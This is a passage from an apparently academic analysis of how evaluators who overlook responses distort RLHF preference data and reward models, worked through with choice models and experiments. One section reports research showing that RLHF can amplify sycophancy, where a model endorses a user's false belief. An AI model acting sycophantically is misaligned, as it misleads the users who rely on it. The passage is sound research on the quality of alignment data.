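More careful reading would not necessarily make verdicts stable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 evaluators compare pairs of responses and justify each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One evaluator chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

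Wu concludes that evaluators construct preferences when asked for them. Shallow reading could have a similar effect, because someone who skims two responses may not remember which one they picked. Ignoring one response completely is a less convincing explanation, because an evaluator who had read only the chosen response would not have recognized the text on the next page. Some participants did remember their choice, since they gave justifications that fitted the response they had originally selected, although they reported nothing wrong.

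Ratings are also unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A greeting leaves almost nothing to skip, so partial reading cannot explain the spread, though careless clicking could. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the absence of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They classed four as measurement errors, including one in which the person had apparently not read carefully. Because all 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, these proportions do not show how common each problem is among evaluators generally.

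Inconsistency can also shift the overall result. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the participants rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the least consistent participants changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention is the main cause, partly because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. But attention checks are designed to catch people who are hardly reading, so someone who reads the first half of every response could pass them.

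An evaluator's state may affect both how they read and how they judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many evaluators' verdicts in the same direction. In one hypothetical illustration, strain affects 20% of verdicts and makes evaluators 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of response. Evaluators then choose that kind of response 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points more often overall, and collecting more verdicts under the same conditions does not remove the shift. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that little direct evidence comes from people who rank responses.

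### Larger menus

The best evidence for menus of four or more options comes from economists studying how people choose snacks. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, asked 41 students to rate 70 familiar snacks. The students then chose from menus of 4, 9 or 16 pictures, with three seconds for each choice, while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. At the end they could eat the snack they had chosen in a randomly selected trial, which gave them a reason to choose well.

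| Snacks on the menu | Average number seen | Share of the menu seen | Chose the best snack seen | Expected if choosing at random among those seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 83% | 76% | 30% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 54% | 73% | 20% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 34.5% | 69% | 18% |

The choice equation assumes that people always pick the best option they consider. The students did so about three-quarters of the time, so the assumption is only a reasonable approximation here. Many of their mistakes look like memory lapses. When the best snack they had seen was the last new one they looked at, they chose it 83% of the time, compared with only 38% when they had seen it four snacks earlier. An evaluator comparing several long responses may also forget the first by the time they reach the last, and the equation has no term for forgetting.

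The experiment also gives clearer evidence that attention affects choice. Students looked at better snacks only slightly more often than chance would predict, so quality had little influence on which snacks they saw. The researchers placed the snacks at random, so the one in the centre of a nine-snack menu was no better on average than the others. Students still chose it almost 60% more often than snacks elsewhere, so its position must have caused the difference. With four snacks, the effect was much weaker, and students were only slightly more likely to choose from the upper row.

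Time pressure partly explains why people overlook options. In an earlier eye-tracking study of brand displays, *Preference in the harried eye of the beholder*, people with less time looked faster and ignored some of what was displayed. But students who had three seconds for each set of four snacks missed 17% of the snacks, even though Reutskaja and colleagues calculate that looking at all four would have taken only about 1.5 seconds.

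Evaluators of text have minutes instead of seconds, and if they have to rank a menu, they must at least place every response in the ranking. But a picture takes a third of a second to look at, while a response can take a minute to read, and the lottery experiment of Aguiar and colleagues suggests that people miss more options when each one takes more effort to understand. At the lengths found in HelpSteer3-Preference, a conversation of 2,638 characters and a menu of four responses of 1,695 characters each would total 9,418 characters, or about 1,600 words. With nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's evaluators ranked at once, the total would be about 3,000 words. PreferRead and the two eye-tracking studies of AI responses tested only pairs, so they don't show how many responses an evaluator reads in menus of these sizes.

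## How unread options bias a reward model

The reading studies could not establish how often evaluators ignore a whole response, but the effect of any given rate on a reward model can be calculated.

### The share equation for two responses

Let m_A be the probability that an evaluator considers only response A, m_B the probability that they consider only B, and m the probability that they consider both, so that m_A + m_B + m = 1. Let s be the probability that A wins when an evaluator considers both. The choice equation sets s to 1 or 0, because everyone shares one preference ordering. Here tastes may vary. Someone who considers only one response picks it, so A's share of the choices is

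π(A) = m_A + m·s.

Suppose s = 0.8, so 80% of evaluators who consider both options choose A. If everyone considered both, the reward model would learn a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If 15% of evaluators consider only A and another 15% consider only B, A's share is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 71%. The learned gap is then ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90, which has the right sign but is about a third too small. If instead 5% consider only A and 45% consider only B, A's share is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 45%. The learned gap is then −0.20, so the reward model scores B higher than A.

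The order reverses when m_A + m·s falls below 1/2. Writing 1/2 as (m_A + m_B + m)/2 and rearranging gives

m(2s − 1) < m_B − m_A.

The left side is A's lead among evaluators who considered both responses, as a share of all evaluators. The right side is the share of evaluators who considered only B minus the share who considered only A. In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.4. Very little neglect can reverse a weak preference. With s = 0.52 and m_A = 0, the preference reverses if 5% of evaluators consider only B, since 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038, which is less than 0.05. Even a unanimous preference for A (s = 1) reverses once more than half of evaluators consider only B.

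Neglect also limits the reward gap a model can learn between A and B. Evaluators who consider only B choose it, however bad it is. If they make up a fraction m_B of evaluators, A's share of choices cannot exceed 1 − m_B, so the learned gap cannot exceed ln[(1 − m_B)/m_B]. This limit is 4.60 if 1% of evaluators consider only B, 2.94 at 5% and 1.73 at 15%.

| A's share among evaluators who consider both | Gap with full attention | Gap learned when 15% consider only A and 15% only B | Gap learned when 5% consider only A and 45% only B |
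|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.62 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.48 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.68 | 0.18 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 1.73 | 0.20 |

When evaluators neglect both responses equally often, a small gap shrinks to about m times its true size, here 70%, and a large gap shrinks much more. This matters most for rare, serious faults. Suppose B contains dangerous advice, and 99% of the evaluators who read both responses reject it. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, training with τ = 1 would reduce B's probability to 1% using the correct gap, but only to 16% using the learned gap of 1.68.

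*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early RLHF paper in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, allows for such a cap. It assumes a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people make some errors however large the gap in reward. A's share is then 0.05 + 0.9s, the same as if 5% of evaluators considered only A and 5% only B. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the earlier paper does not explain why it uses 10%, and estimates the rate from the data instead. This adjustment works only if evaluators overlook A and B equally often. For the 45% share above, the 10% version gives s = (0.45 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.44, which still wrongly ranks A below B.

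If evaluators neglect both options equally often, and at the same rate in every pair, the same response still wins each direct comparison. The only mistake is in the link function, the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes a training method that works without knowledge of the link function, so it could in principle tolerate this kind of neglect. The standard loss can still misorder responses that evaluators never compared directly. Suppose A is 6 points better than C, and evaluators compare the two. Response B is 4 points better than C, but the data connect them only through D, which is 2 points below B and 2 above C. Neglect caps the gap the reward model can learn from any one pair, so it shrinks the 6-point gap proportionally more than the 2-point gaps. With 15% neglect on each side, the model learns a gap of 1.72 between A and C, and gaps of 1.19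 between B and D and between D and C. It therefore places B 2.38 points above C and A only 1.72 above C, although A is the better response.

### When neglect becomes bias

What matters next is why evaluators overlook a response. Suppose 30% of them read only the response on the left of the screen. When A is on the left, its share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%, and when it is on the right, 56%. If the developer assigns sides at random, the average is 71%, exactly as with 15% neglect of each response. The reward model receives the text without its position, so it cannot learn to reward the left-hand side. Randomisation turns a strong position effect into mere shrinkage. That protection disappears if the developer always shows the newer model's response on the left, because the reward model can then learn to favour the newer model's style. (PreferRead, which did randomise, found no significant bias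 towards either side.)

Randomising the sides does not correct for salience that comes from the text itself. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one has headings and bullet points while the other is plain prose. If 30% of evaluators consider only the formatted response, 5% consider only the plain one, and the remaining 65% consider both, the formatted response wins 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 62.5% of the time. Formatting is part of the reward model's input, so the model learns that headings and bullets are worth 0.51 points, although people who read both responses are indifferent. A plain response would have to win 69% of the time among people who consider both to win half of all comparisons, since 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.69 ≈ 0.50.

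The same calculation applies to evaluators who judge by appearance. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where visitors compare chatbots, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting. A visitor who picks the longer answer without reading it adds to the share of evaluators who considered only that answer, because the contents of the other did not influence the choice.

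Reward models tend to favour structure and length. In tests reported in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models that predict preferences favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that longer responses are slightly over-represented among chosen ones and that RLHF greatly amplifies this skew.

These findings do not show that inattention causes the bias, since longer answers may be better on average and some people like headings. Part of the bias also arises after the evaluators have finished. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the suspect features correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that responses also grow longer when developers train against written criteria instead of human comparisons, because most of those criteria reward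 a response for including something. Not all reward models favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared concise and padded answers to school mathematics questions, and found that an older reward model rewarded verbosity while some state-of-the-art ones penalised it.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of removing the effect of length altogether lowered the overall accuracy of reward models and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where evaluators favoured the longer response. A bonus for length can reflect both a real preference for detail and neglect of short answers, and these methods remove both. A developer who knew the reading rates could subtract only the effect of neglect.

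### Why a good fit proves nothing

In one important case, a model built on a wrong assumption about which options evaluators consider still predicts their choices perfectly, so checking its predictions would not reveal the error.

Suppose all responses are equally good, so that an evaluator who considers two of them picks one at random. Evaluators consider each response independently, with a probability γ that depends on its salience. If they notice neither response, they look again. Horan (2018), in *Random Consideration and Choice*, analyses this forced-choice version of independent consideration. On each look, the evaluator chooses A with probability

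γ(A)(1 − γ(B)) + ½γ(A)γ(B) = ½γ(A)(2 − γ(B)),

and B with probability ½γ(B)(2 − γ(A)). Looking again scales both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels in the odds:

π(A)/π(B) = [γ(A)/(2 − γ(A))] ÷ [γ(B)/(2 − γ(B))].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the score r = log[γ/(2 − γ)].

For example, suppose evaluators have no preference among A, B and C, and let γ be 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. The scores are −0.20, −0.85 and −1.73. A beats B 65.6% of the time, B beats C 70.8%, and A beats C 82.3%, which is exactly what the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two figures. A reward model with these scores would predict new comparisons as well as any model could, but the scores measure only salience. Evaluators who read every response and preferred A to B and B to C could produce the same frequencies. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons would not expose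 the error, because evaluators leave responses unread in those comparisons as well.

The fit is exact only for pairs. When evaluators choose from all three responses, the probability that they choose A on each look is γ(A)[1 − (γ(B) + γ(C))/2 + γ(B)γ(C)/3]. After allowing for repeated looks, the shares for A, B and C are 56.5%, 30.2% and 13.3%. The Plackett–Luce model with the scores from the pairs predicts 57.5%, 30.1% and 12.4%. To notice the difference, a developer would need about 10,000 choices from this menu, which would reduce the standard error to half a percentage point.

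The Plackett–Luce model fits worse when the responses differ in quality. Horan proves that if evaluators rank the options strictly, then in any group of three, only the middle-ranked option changes the odds between the other two. In the earlier example, an evaluator prefers A to B to C and notices them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Adding B to a menu of A and C doubles the odds of A against C, from 0.28 to 0.56, but under the Plackett–Luce model they would stay the same. A poor fit can therefore be a warning that evaluators are not considering every option, though differences in taste between people can also cause it.

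### One choice from four, counted as three wins

*Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) uses the term *rank breaking* for converting one choice from a menu into several pairwise wins for the chosen option, as researchers have done with the Community Alignment dataset.

When evaluators consider every option, converting their choices into pairs is sound. Under the Plackett–Luce model, each option x wins a menu with probability proportional to exp r(x). The pairs from that menu therefore record A beating B and B beating A in the ratio exp r(A) to exp r(B), as the Bradley–Terry model requires. For partial rankings, according to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), splitting them into all the pairs they imply and weighting those pairs equally can give wrong scores even with unlimited data. Full rankings can be split, but *Principled Reinforcement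 Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows that fitting each one as a whole uses the data more efficiently than InstructGPT's method of splitting it into pairs.

Suppose that all four responses are equally good, and that every evaluator reads the first three but only half read the fourth. The fourth wins 0.5 × 1/4 = 12.5% of the time, and each of the others wins 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 29.2%. The conversion gives each of the others a lead of ln(29.2/12.5) = 0.85 over the fourth. The fourth loses 87.5% of the choices, and 57% of those losses (50 of the 87.5 points) come from evaluators who never read it.

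A snack experiment by Reutskaja and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often an option might be recorded as beating one the evaluator never saw. Students saw an average of 3.3 of the four snacks on a menu, leaving 0.7 unseen. If they always chose a snack they had seen, rank breaking would have turned each choice into three wins, one over each of the other snacks, and 23% of those wins (0.7/3) would have been over snacks the student had not seen.

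Suppose next that the fourth response is the best, and that the 40% of evaluators who read it all choose it. If the other three are equally good, each wins 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the fourth response ln 2 = 0.69 points above them. But if one of the three is clearly better than the other two, it wins the other 60%, and the model scores the best response 0.41 points below it. Whether the fourth response ranks first therefore depends on how the other votes split, which is unrelated to its quality.

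Zhang and colleagues paid evaluators for the Community Alignment dataset by the hour, which gives people less reason to rush than payment per task, and collected written reasons for 44% of the comparisons. A reason such as "I preferred Response D for its measured advice" suggests that the evaluator read D, but doesn't show whether they read A, B or C. At the start of each conversation, a model wrote three of the four responses together, with instructions to make them reflect diverse values, while the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama. If the ordinary answer stood out, a reward model could learn any resulting difference in attention as a preference about style.

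### What training on such scores rewards

The formatting bonus of 0.51 can greatly change how often the trained model formats its answers, even though it looks small beside a real difference in quality. Suppose the starting model writes formatted and plain versions of an equally good answer equally often. By the formula for the best solution, the formatted share rises from 50% to 62.5% at τ = 1 and to 99.4% at τ = 0.1.

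*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a feature more common whenever the feature has a positive covariance with exp(score/τ) among the starting model's responses. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the size of the change also depends on how much the starting model's responses vary in whether they have it. If that model used formatting only 1% of the time, training at τ = 1 would raise the figure to 1.7%.

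Developers can also use the scores without further training by generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Only the order of the scores matters here, so shrinking them without changing that order has no effect. But if the reward model gives formatted responses a bonus of any size, they will beat plain responses that are equally good. For example, if four drafts are equally good and each has an independent 50% chance of being formatted, the winner is formatted unless all four are plain, which is 15 times out of 16.

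Shapira and colleagues tested their predictions on *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

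The experiment shows that the sign of a reward gap predicts the direction of change, but not that unread text causes the gap. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because evaluators find agreement supportive or share the user's misconception. Evaluators who skipped corrections would produce the same gap. The human data also skew only slightly toward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that evaluators chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

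Reversed gaps do more damage. In the example where A's share fell to 45%, the trained model would almost certainly write A at τ = 0.1 if the gap were correct. With the learned gap, it is 7.4 times as likely to write B as A, so A's probability falls from 50% to 12%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this kind of failure by splitting the score into true acceptability and a spurious feature that was rewarded in the preference data. It constructs a case in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive during training.

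A common safeguard is to average the scores of several reward models. Liu and colleagues explain that this makes the trained model less sensitive to errors specific to any one of them. But reward models fitted to the same comparisons share the errors that come from evaluators overlooking options, so averaging does not remove those errors.

### When the learner assumes the wrong set of options

In Freedman and colleagues' peanut example, the robot wrongly assumed that the shopper had considered both packs. They call this kind of mistake *choice set misspecification*, and sort cases by how the options the learner assumes relate to those the person considered, and by whether the person considered the best option. Inattention corresponds to A2 and B2 in the table, where the learner assumes all the options the person considered and other options too.

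| Class | What the learner assumes the person considered | Did the person consider the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real options and some extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real options and some extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real options and some extra ones | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the real options and some extra ones | No | 2.059 |

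The figures come from simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and varying amounts of lava. A simulated person, who knew the penalties for lava and for each step, demonstrated the best route in their choice set. The learner started with no information about either penalty, inferred both from the demonstration, and planned its own route of up to 35 steps. *Regret* is the true reward it lost compared with a learner given the person's real choice set, so a negative figure means that being wrong about the choice set happened to increase the reward. Freedman and colleagues ran six randomly drawn pairs of choice sets on each grid, giving 24 trials per class.

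Class B3 had by far the worst average regret, but a few extreme trials dominate that average, including one with a regret of 24.7. The standard deviation across B3's trials is 6.4, which gives the average a standard error of about 1.3. The apparent benefit of A2 is far smaller than its standard error of 0.1.

B3 requires the person both to overlook an option and to consider one that the learner believes was unavailable. Freedman and colleagues trace its severity to cases where the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's assumed set. The learner then infers the opposite of the person's real preferences. This cannot happen in B2 if the person considered at least two options, because the learner's set also contains the option they turned down.

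That protection is missing in a pair. If an evaluator reads only one of two responses and the unread one was better, they have chosen the worst option in the learner's set. The fairly mild average for B2 therefore doesn't show that the effect is mild for reward models trained on pairs. If A is the better response in the share equation, m_A is the frequency of A2 and m_B is the frequency of B2. In A2, the learner reaches the right conclusion from a choice made without comparing the responses.

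Freedman and colleagues also prove that choice set errors cause no regret on average under certain symmetry conditions. The person must make the same choice from either set, and the learner's set must be as likely to be too small as too large in the same way. Inattention violates the second condition, because a learner that assumes full attention never assumes too few options. Their most realistic simulation was also asymmetric. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so missed one that avoided the lava altogether. Regret was 0.67, about three times the B2 average.

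### How much a wrong model of the evaluator matters

Theorists disagree about whether a small mistake in modelling people causes only a small mistake in the inferred reward. Most of them study learning from sequences of actions, so their results apply to text comparisons only by analogy.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner assumes and still produce data that lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's behaviour has to deviate from the learner's model at precisely the actions in the dataset. They also prove that the expected squared error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, provided that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly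 concave in the reward parameters.

Neglect can violate that condition. Write p for the probability that A wins when an evaluator considers both responses. As the reward gap changes, the second derivative of log(m_A + m·p) has the same sign as m_A(1 − 2p) − m·p². If 15% of evaluators consider only A (m_A = 0.15), 15% only B, and the other 70% both (m = 0.70), this is positive whenever p is below 0.30, so the logarithm is convex once A is more than about 0.87 points worse than B. As with the cap, this happens because a very bad response keeps winning at a constant rate however much worse it becomes. The error may still be modest, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is.

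Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild mistakes in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the true and learned rewards, since two reward functions can be close together and still rank behaviour in opposite ways. For example, in the share equation with s = 0.52, if 5% of evaluators consider only B, the gap changes from 0.08 to −0.02, a difference of only 0.10 that reverses the order. If 15% of evaluators consider only A and another 15% only B, a gap of 2.94 shrinks to 1.48, a difference of 1.46 that leaves the order intact.

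*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming people aim for the best option and make random errors harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward without "seeing" a better one further away. A learner that expected random errors inferred that the nearby reward was about as good as the distant one. Reward models also assume that evaluators make random errors, so they can overrate a chosen response when the evaluator didn't read a better one.

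A recent remedy is to give less weight to choices that may be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each choice. It then replaces σ(r(A) − r(B)) with σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where β is smaller for choices that are more likely to be biased, so that these affect the scores less. In the main experiments, simulated evaluators favoured the biased answer three times out of four, and the method still produced models that more often preferred the unbiased one.

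The loss function shows how well biased verdicts must be detected. When the two scores start equal, biased verdicts push them toward the wrong order with a force proportional to 0.75 times their β, and sound verdicts push them toward the correct order with a force proportional to 0.25 times theirs. The model learns the correct order only if β for biased verdicts is less than a third of β for sound ones. Horter and colleagues used questions with known biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, that leave traces in the chosen answer. A choice made without reading the alternative may leave no such trace, because the chosen response can be good even when the unread one is better.

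## What choice frequencies reveal when menus vary, and when they are always pairs

A single choice does not show whether the evaluator read the alternatives, but choices from different menus can. Suppose evaluators choose response A less often after a developer removes response B from the menu. Removing B cannot make A a worse answer, so B must have been affecting how much attention A received. Economists use such changes to infer preferences without observing which options people considered. The preferences they can infer depend on which menus people see and on the economists' assumptions about attention.

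### When evaluators may choose nothing

Independent consideration is the easiest case. The evaluator notices each option A with a fixed probability γ(A), independently of the other options, and chooses nothing if they notice nothing. Manzini and Mariotti point out that when A is the only option on the menu, its choice frequency equals γ(A), because the evaluator chooses A whenever they notice it.

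Removing an option from the menu shows how it ranks against the others. If B is removed, the shares of options better than B stay the same, while the shares of worse options rise by a factor of 1/(1 − γ(B)), because the evaluator no longer has to miss B to choose them. In the earlier example, the evaluator preferred A to B and B to C, with γ equal to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and chose them 20%, 40% and 36% of the time. Removing B leaves A at 20% and doubles C's share to 72%, so A ranks above B and B ranks above C. The share for choosing nothing also doubles, from 4% to 8%. Developers can test the model by checking whether removing B raises every share it affects by the same factor in every menu.

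In this model, how often the evaluator chooses an option is a poor guide to its place in the ranking. With the same preferences and γ equal to 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, the evaluator chooses A 30% of the time and C 21% when all three are on the menu. If B is removed, A stays at 30% while C rises to 42%, overtaking A.

Single-option menus are not essential. With at least three options, the rates of choosing nothing from pairs are enough to calculate γ:

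γ(A) = 1 − √[P(nothing from A, B) × P(nothing from A, C) / P(nothing from B, C)].

In the first example these rates are 40%, 8% and 5%, which gives γ(A) = 1 − √0.64 = 0.2. The pairs also reveal the preference order. Offered A and B, the evaluator chooses A 20% of the time, which is every time they notice it. If they preferred B, they would choose A only when they noticed A and missed B, which would happen 10% of the time.

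### Why a forced choice weakens the method

Evaluators who must choose always take the only response on offer, so a single-option menu gives no information about γ. The test based on removing options also fails, because the remaining shares must add up to 100% and so rise even when the removed option was the worst.

A developer who has evaluators' choices from a set of three responses and from each pair within it can still recover the order, because only the middle-ranked response changes the odds between the other two when it is added. It shifts those odds towards the better response, since an evaluator who notices it will no longer choose the worst but may still choose the best.

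Forced choices from pairs alone only partly identify the preference order. In the forced-choice version of the first example, A beats B 33.3% of the time, B beats C 52.6%, and A beats C 21.7%. An evaluator who prefers B to C and C to A, with γ equal to 5/18 for A, 5/14 for B and 1/2 for C, would produce the same figures. For example, when offered A and B, this evaluator chooses A with probability 5/18 × 9/14 = 0.179 and B with probability 0.357, which again gives A a third of the choices.

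No other ordering fits. If an evaluator prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the model implies that

(odds of X against Y) × (odds of Y against Z) ÷ (odds of X against Z) = 1/(1 − γ(Y)),

which must exceed 1. For A, B and C in that order the left side is 0.5 × 1.11 ÷ 0.278 = 2. It is also 2 for the orders B, C, A and C, A, B, and 1/2 for the other three, which rules those out. The order C, A, B would need γ(B) = 2, which is impossible. The two orderings that remain disagree about whether A is the best response or the worst.

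### The random attention model

Independent consideration may be wrong, so Cattaneo and colleagues assume much less. Their *random attention model* keeps the choice equation and adds one restriction, *monotonic attention*. If T is a consideration set that does not contain option b, then

μ(T|S) ≤ μ(T|S without b).

The assumption is that removing an option from the menu cannot make any consideration set without that option less likely, because consideration sets compete for attention. Independent consideration, logit attention and elimination by aspects all satisfy this condition. It can fail if the probability of noticing an option depends on what else is on the menu.

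The evidence the model uses is a violation of *regularity*, the principle that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the share of an option already there. Every random utility model obeys regularity. These hypothetical choice frequencies violate it twice:

| Menu | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| A, B | 70% | 30% | – |
| A, C | 40% | – | 60% |
| B, C | – | 60% | 40% |

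Removing B lowers A's share from 50% to 40%. Under monotonic attention, this proves that evaluators prefer A to B. The proof divides A's 50% into occasions when evaluators had considered B and occasions when they had not. On the occasions without B, the consideration set was {A} or {A, C}. Each of these sets is at least as likely when the menu contains only A and C, and evaluators would choose A from it there as well. These occasions therefore account for no more than A's share of the smaller menu, which is 40%. On at least 10% of occasions, then, evaluators considered both A and B and chose A. In general,

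P(considers b and chooses a from S) ≥ π(a|S) − π(a|S without b).

Removing C lowers B's share from 40% to 30%, so by the same argument evaluators prefer B to C. They therefore prefer A to C, even though C wins 60% of direct comparisons between the two. In this model, evaluators choose C over A only when they overlook A, so they must overlook it 60% of the time when B is absent. B might draw attention to A, for example by resembling it.

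Cattaneo and colleagues prove that these inferences, and those that follow from them by transitivity, are the only ones that monotonic attention supports. They also prove that the model fits a set of choice frequencies if and only if the inferred preferences contain no cycle. This test can reject data even when the choices from pairs look perfectly rational. Suppose evaluators always choose A over B, A over C and B over C, but sometimes choose each of the three when they see all of them. Removing C lowers B's share to zero, which implies that they prefer B to C, but removing B lowers C's share to zero, which implies that they prefer C to B.

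If removing an option never lowers another option's share, every ordering remains possible. The best option can be especially hard to place. In a simulation with five options, Cattaneo and colleagues used logit attention, weighting each set of options an evaluator might consider by the square of its size. The best of n options then has a share of (n + 3)/(2n + 2), which is 83% in a pair, 75% among three and 67% among five. This share always falls as the menu grows, so it never violates regularity. The model recovers the order of the other four options, but the best one could be anywhere in the ranking.

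The method also needs many choices from the same menus. A developer needs about 190 choices from each menu to distinguish a share of 50% from one of 40% at the 5% significance level. The simulations used between 50 and 400 choices from each of 26 menus. In HH-RLHF each prompt has one evaluator, so a developer would have to pool choices from different prompts and assume that their responses are comparable.

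### How a more specific model can rank the best option last

Assuming a specific attention rule yields more conclusions, but they may be false. Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate this with an online shopper who prefers C to A and A to B. The shopper makes 85% of searches on an engine that lists B first, then A, then C. These searches are on a laptop that shows three results (20% of all searches), a tablet that shows two (50%) or a phone that shows one (15%). The remaining 15% are on another engine, where the shopper opens only the top link. That link leads to A, whose page also describes C, or to B if A is unavailable.

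| Products available | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| A, B | 85% | 15% | – |
| A, C | 15% | – | 85% |
| B, C | – | 30% | 70% |

With all three products available, for instance, the shopper sees only B and A on the tablet and chooses A, which accounts for A's 50% share. Logit attention fits this table perfectly, but only with the ordering A, B, C, which puts the shopper's favourite last. A good fit is therefore no more reason to trust the ordering from logit attention than it was to trust the one from the Bradley–Terry model. Under monotonic attention, we can conclude only that the shopper prefers A to B, because removing B lowers A's share from 50% to 15%. This conclusion is correct, and it leaves C's position open.

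### What happens to attention as menus grow

Monotonic attention restricts whole consideration sets, so an individual option can still be considered more often in a larger menu, as A was when B was present. Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rule this out in *Attention Overload* by assuming that the probability of considering an option never rises when the menu grows.

Under this assumption, the hypothetical choices among A, B and C imply a different ranking. Evaluators choose A from all three 50% of the time, so they must consider it at least that often, both then and when only A and C are available. But they choose A over C only 40% of the time, so at least 10% of the time they consider A and choose C instead. They therefore prefer C to A. Similarly, they must consider B at least 40% of the time when the menu is A and B, but they choose it only 30% of the time, so they prefer A to B.

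Attention overload thus gives the order C, A, B, while monotonic attention gives A, B, C. Both models fit every figure in the table. A ranks above B in both orders, but C is the best response in one and the worst in the other. Determining which order is right would require evidence about what evaluators looked at, because more choices from these menus could not distinguish the two models.

The available evidence mostly supports attention overload as an average tendency. In the snack experiment of Reutskaja and colleagues, students saw a smaller share of the snacks as menus grew, and Cattaneo and colleagues cite a later eye-tracking study that found the same pattern. But there can be exceptions to the average. If a third response repeats a claim from the first, for example, evaluators may go back to check the claim, and the first response would then get more attention in the larger menu.

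The random attention model has some empirical support too. Under the model, choices in a travel-mode experiment that Wang and Zhu published in 2025 were consistent with the ranking participants reported, and inconsistent with rankings that put an objectively inferior option first. However, according to *Attention Overload*, monotonicity is one of the more demanding requirements in experiments that observe consideration directly.

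### Why pairs alone reveal nothing

When a developer removes one response from a pair, evaluators who must choose will always take the other. A's share against B can therefore never exceed the 100% it gets alone. Choices from pairs cannot violate regularity, so under monotonic attention they give no information about preferences, however many pairs and evaluators there are.

If evaluators choose A over B 99% of the time, B may still be the better response, because they may overlook it 99% of the time. Neither monotonic attention nor attention overload rules this out. Monotonic attention requires only that evaluators be at least as likely to consider just A when it is the only response as when B is also shown. This is always true, because evaluators always consider a lone response. Attention overload doesn't help for the same reason.

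Larger menus solve the problem only if they overlap. In Community Alignment, evaluators choose from four responses to a prompt, but a developer would also need choices from the same menu with one response removed. Pairs derived from a best-of-four choice can't replace these, because nobody chose from those pairs. They reflect only the original choice and the attention the evaluator paid to the four responses.

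### Assuming that evaluators usually consider both responses

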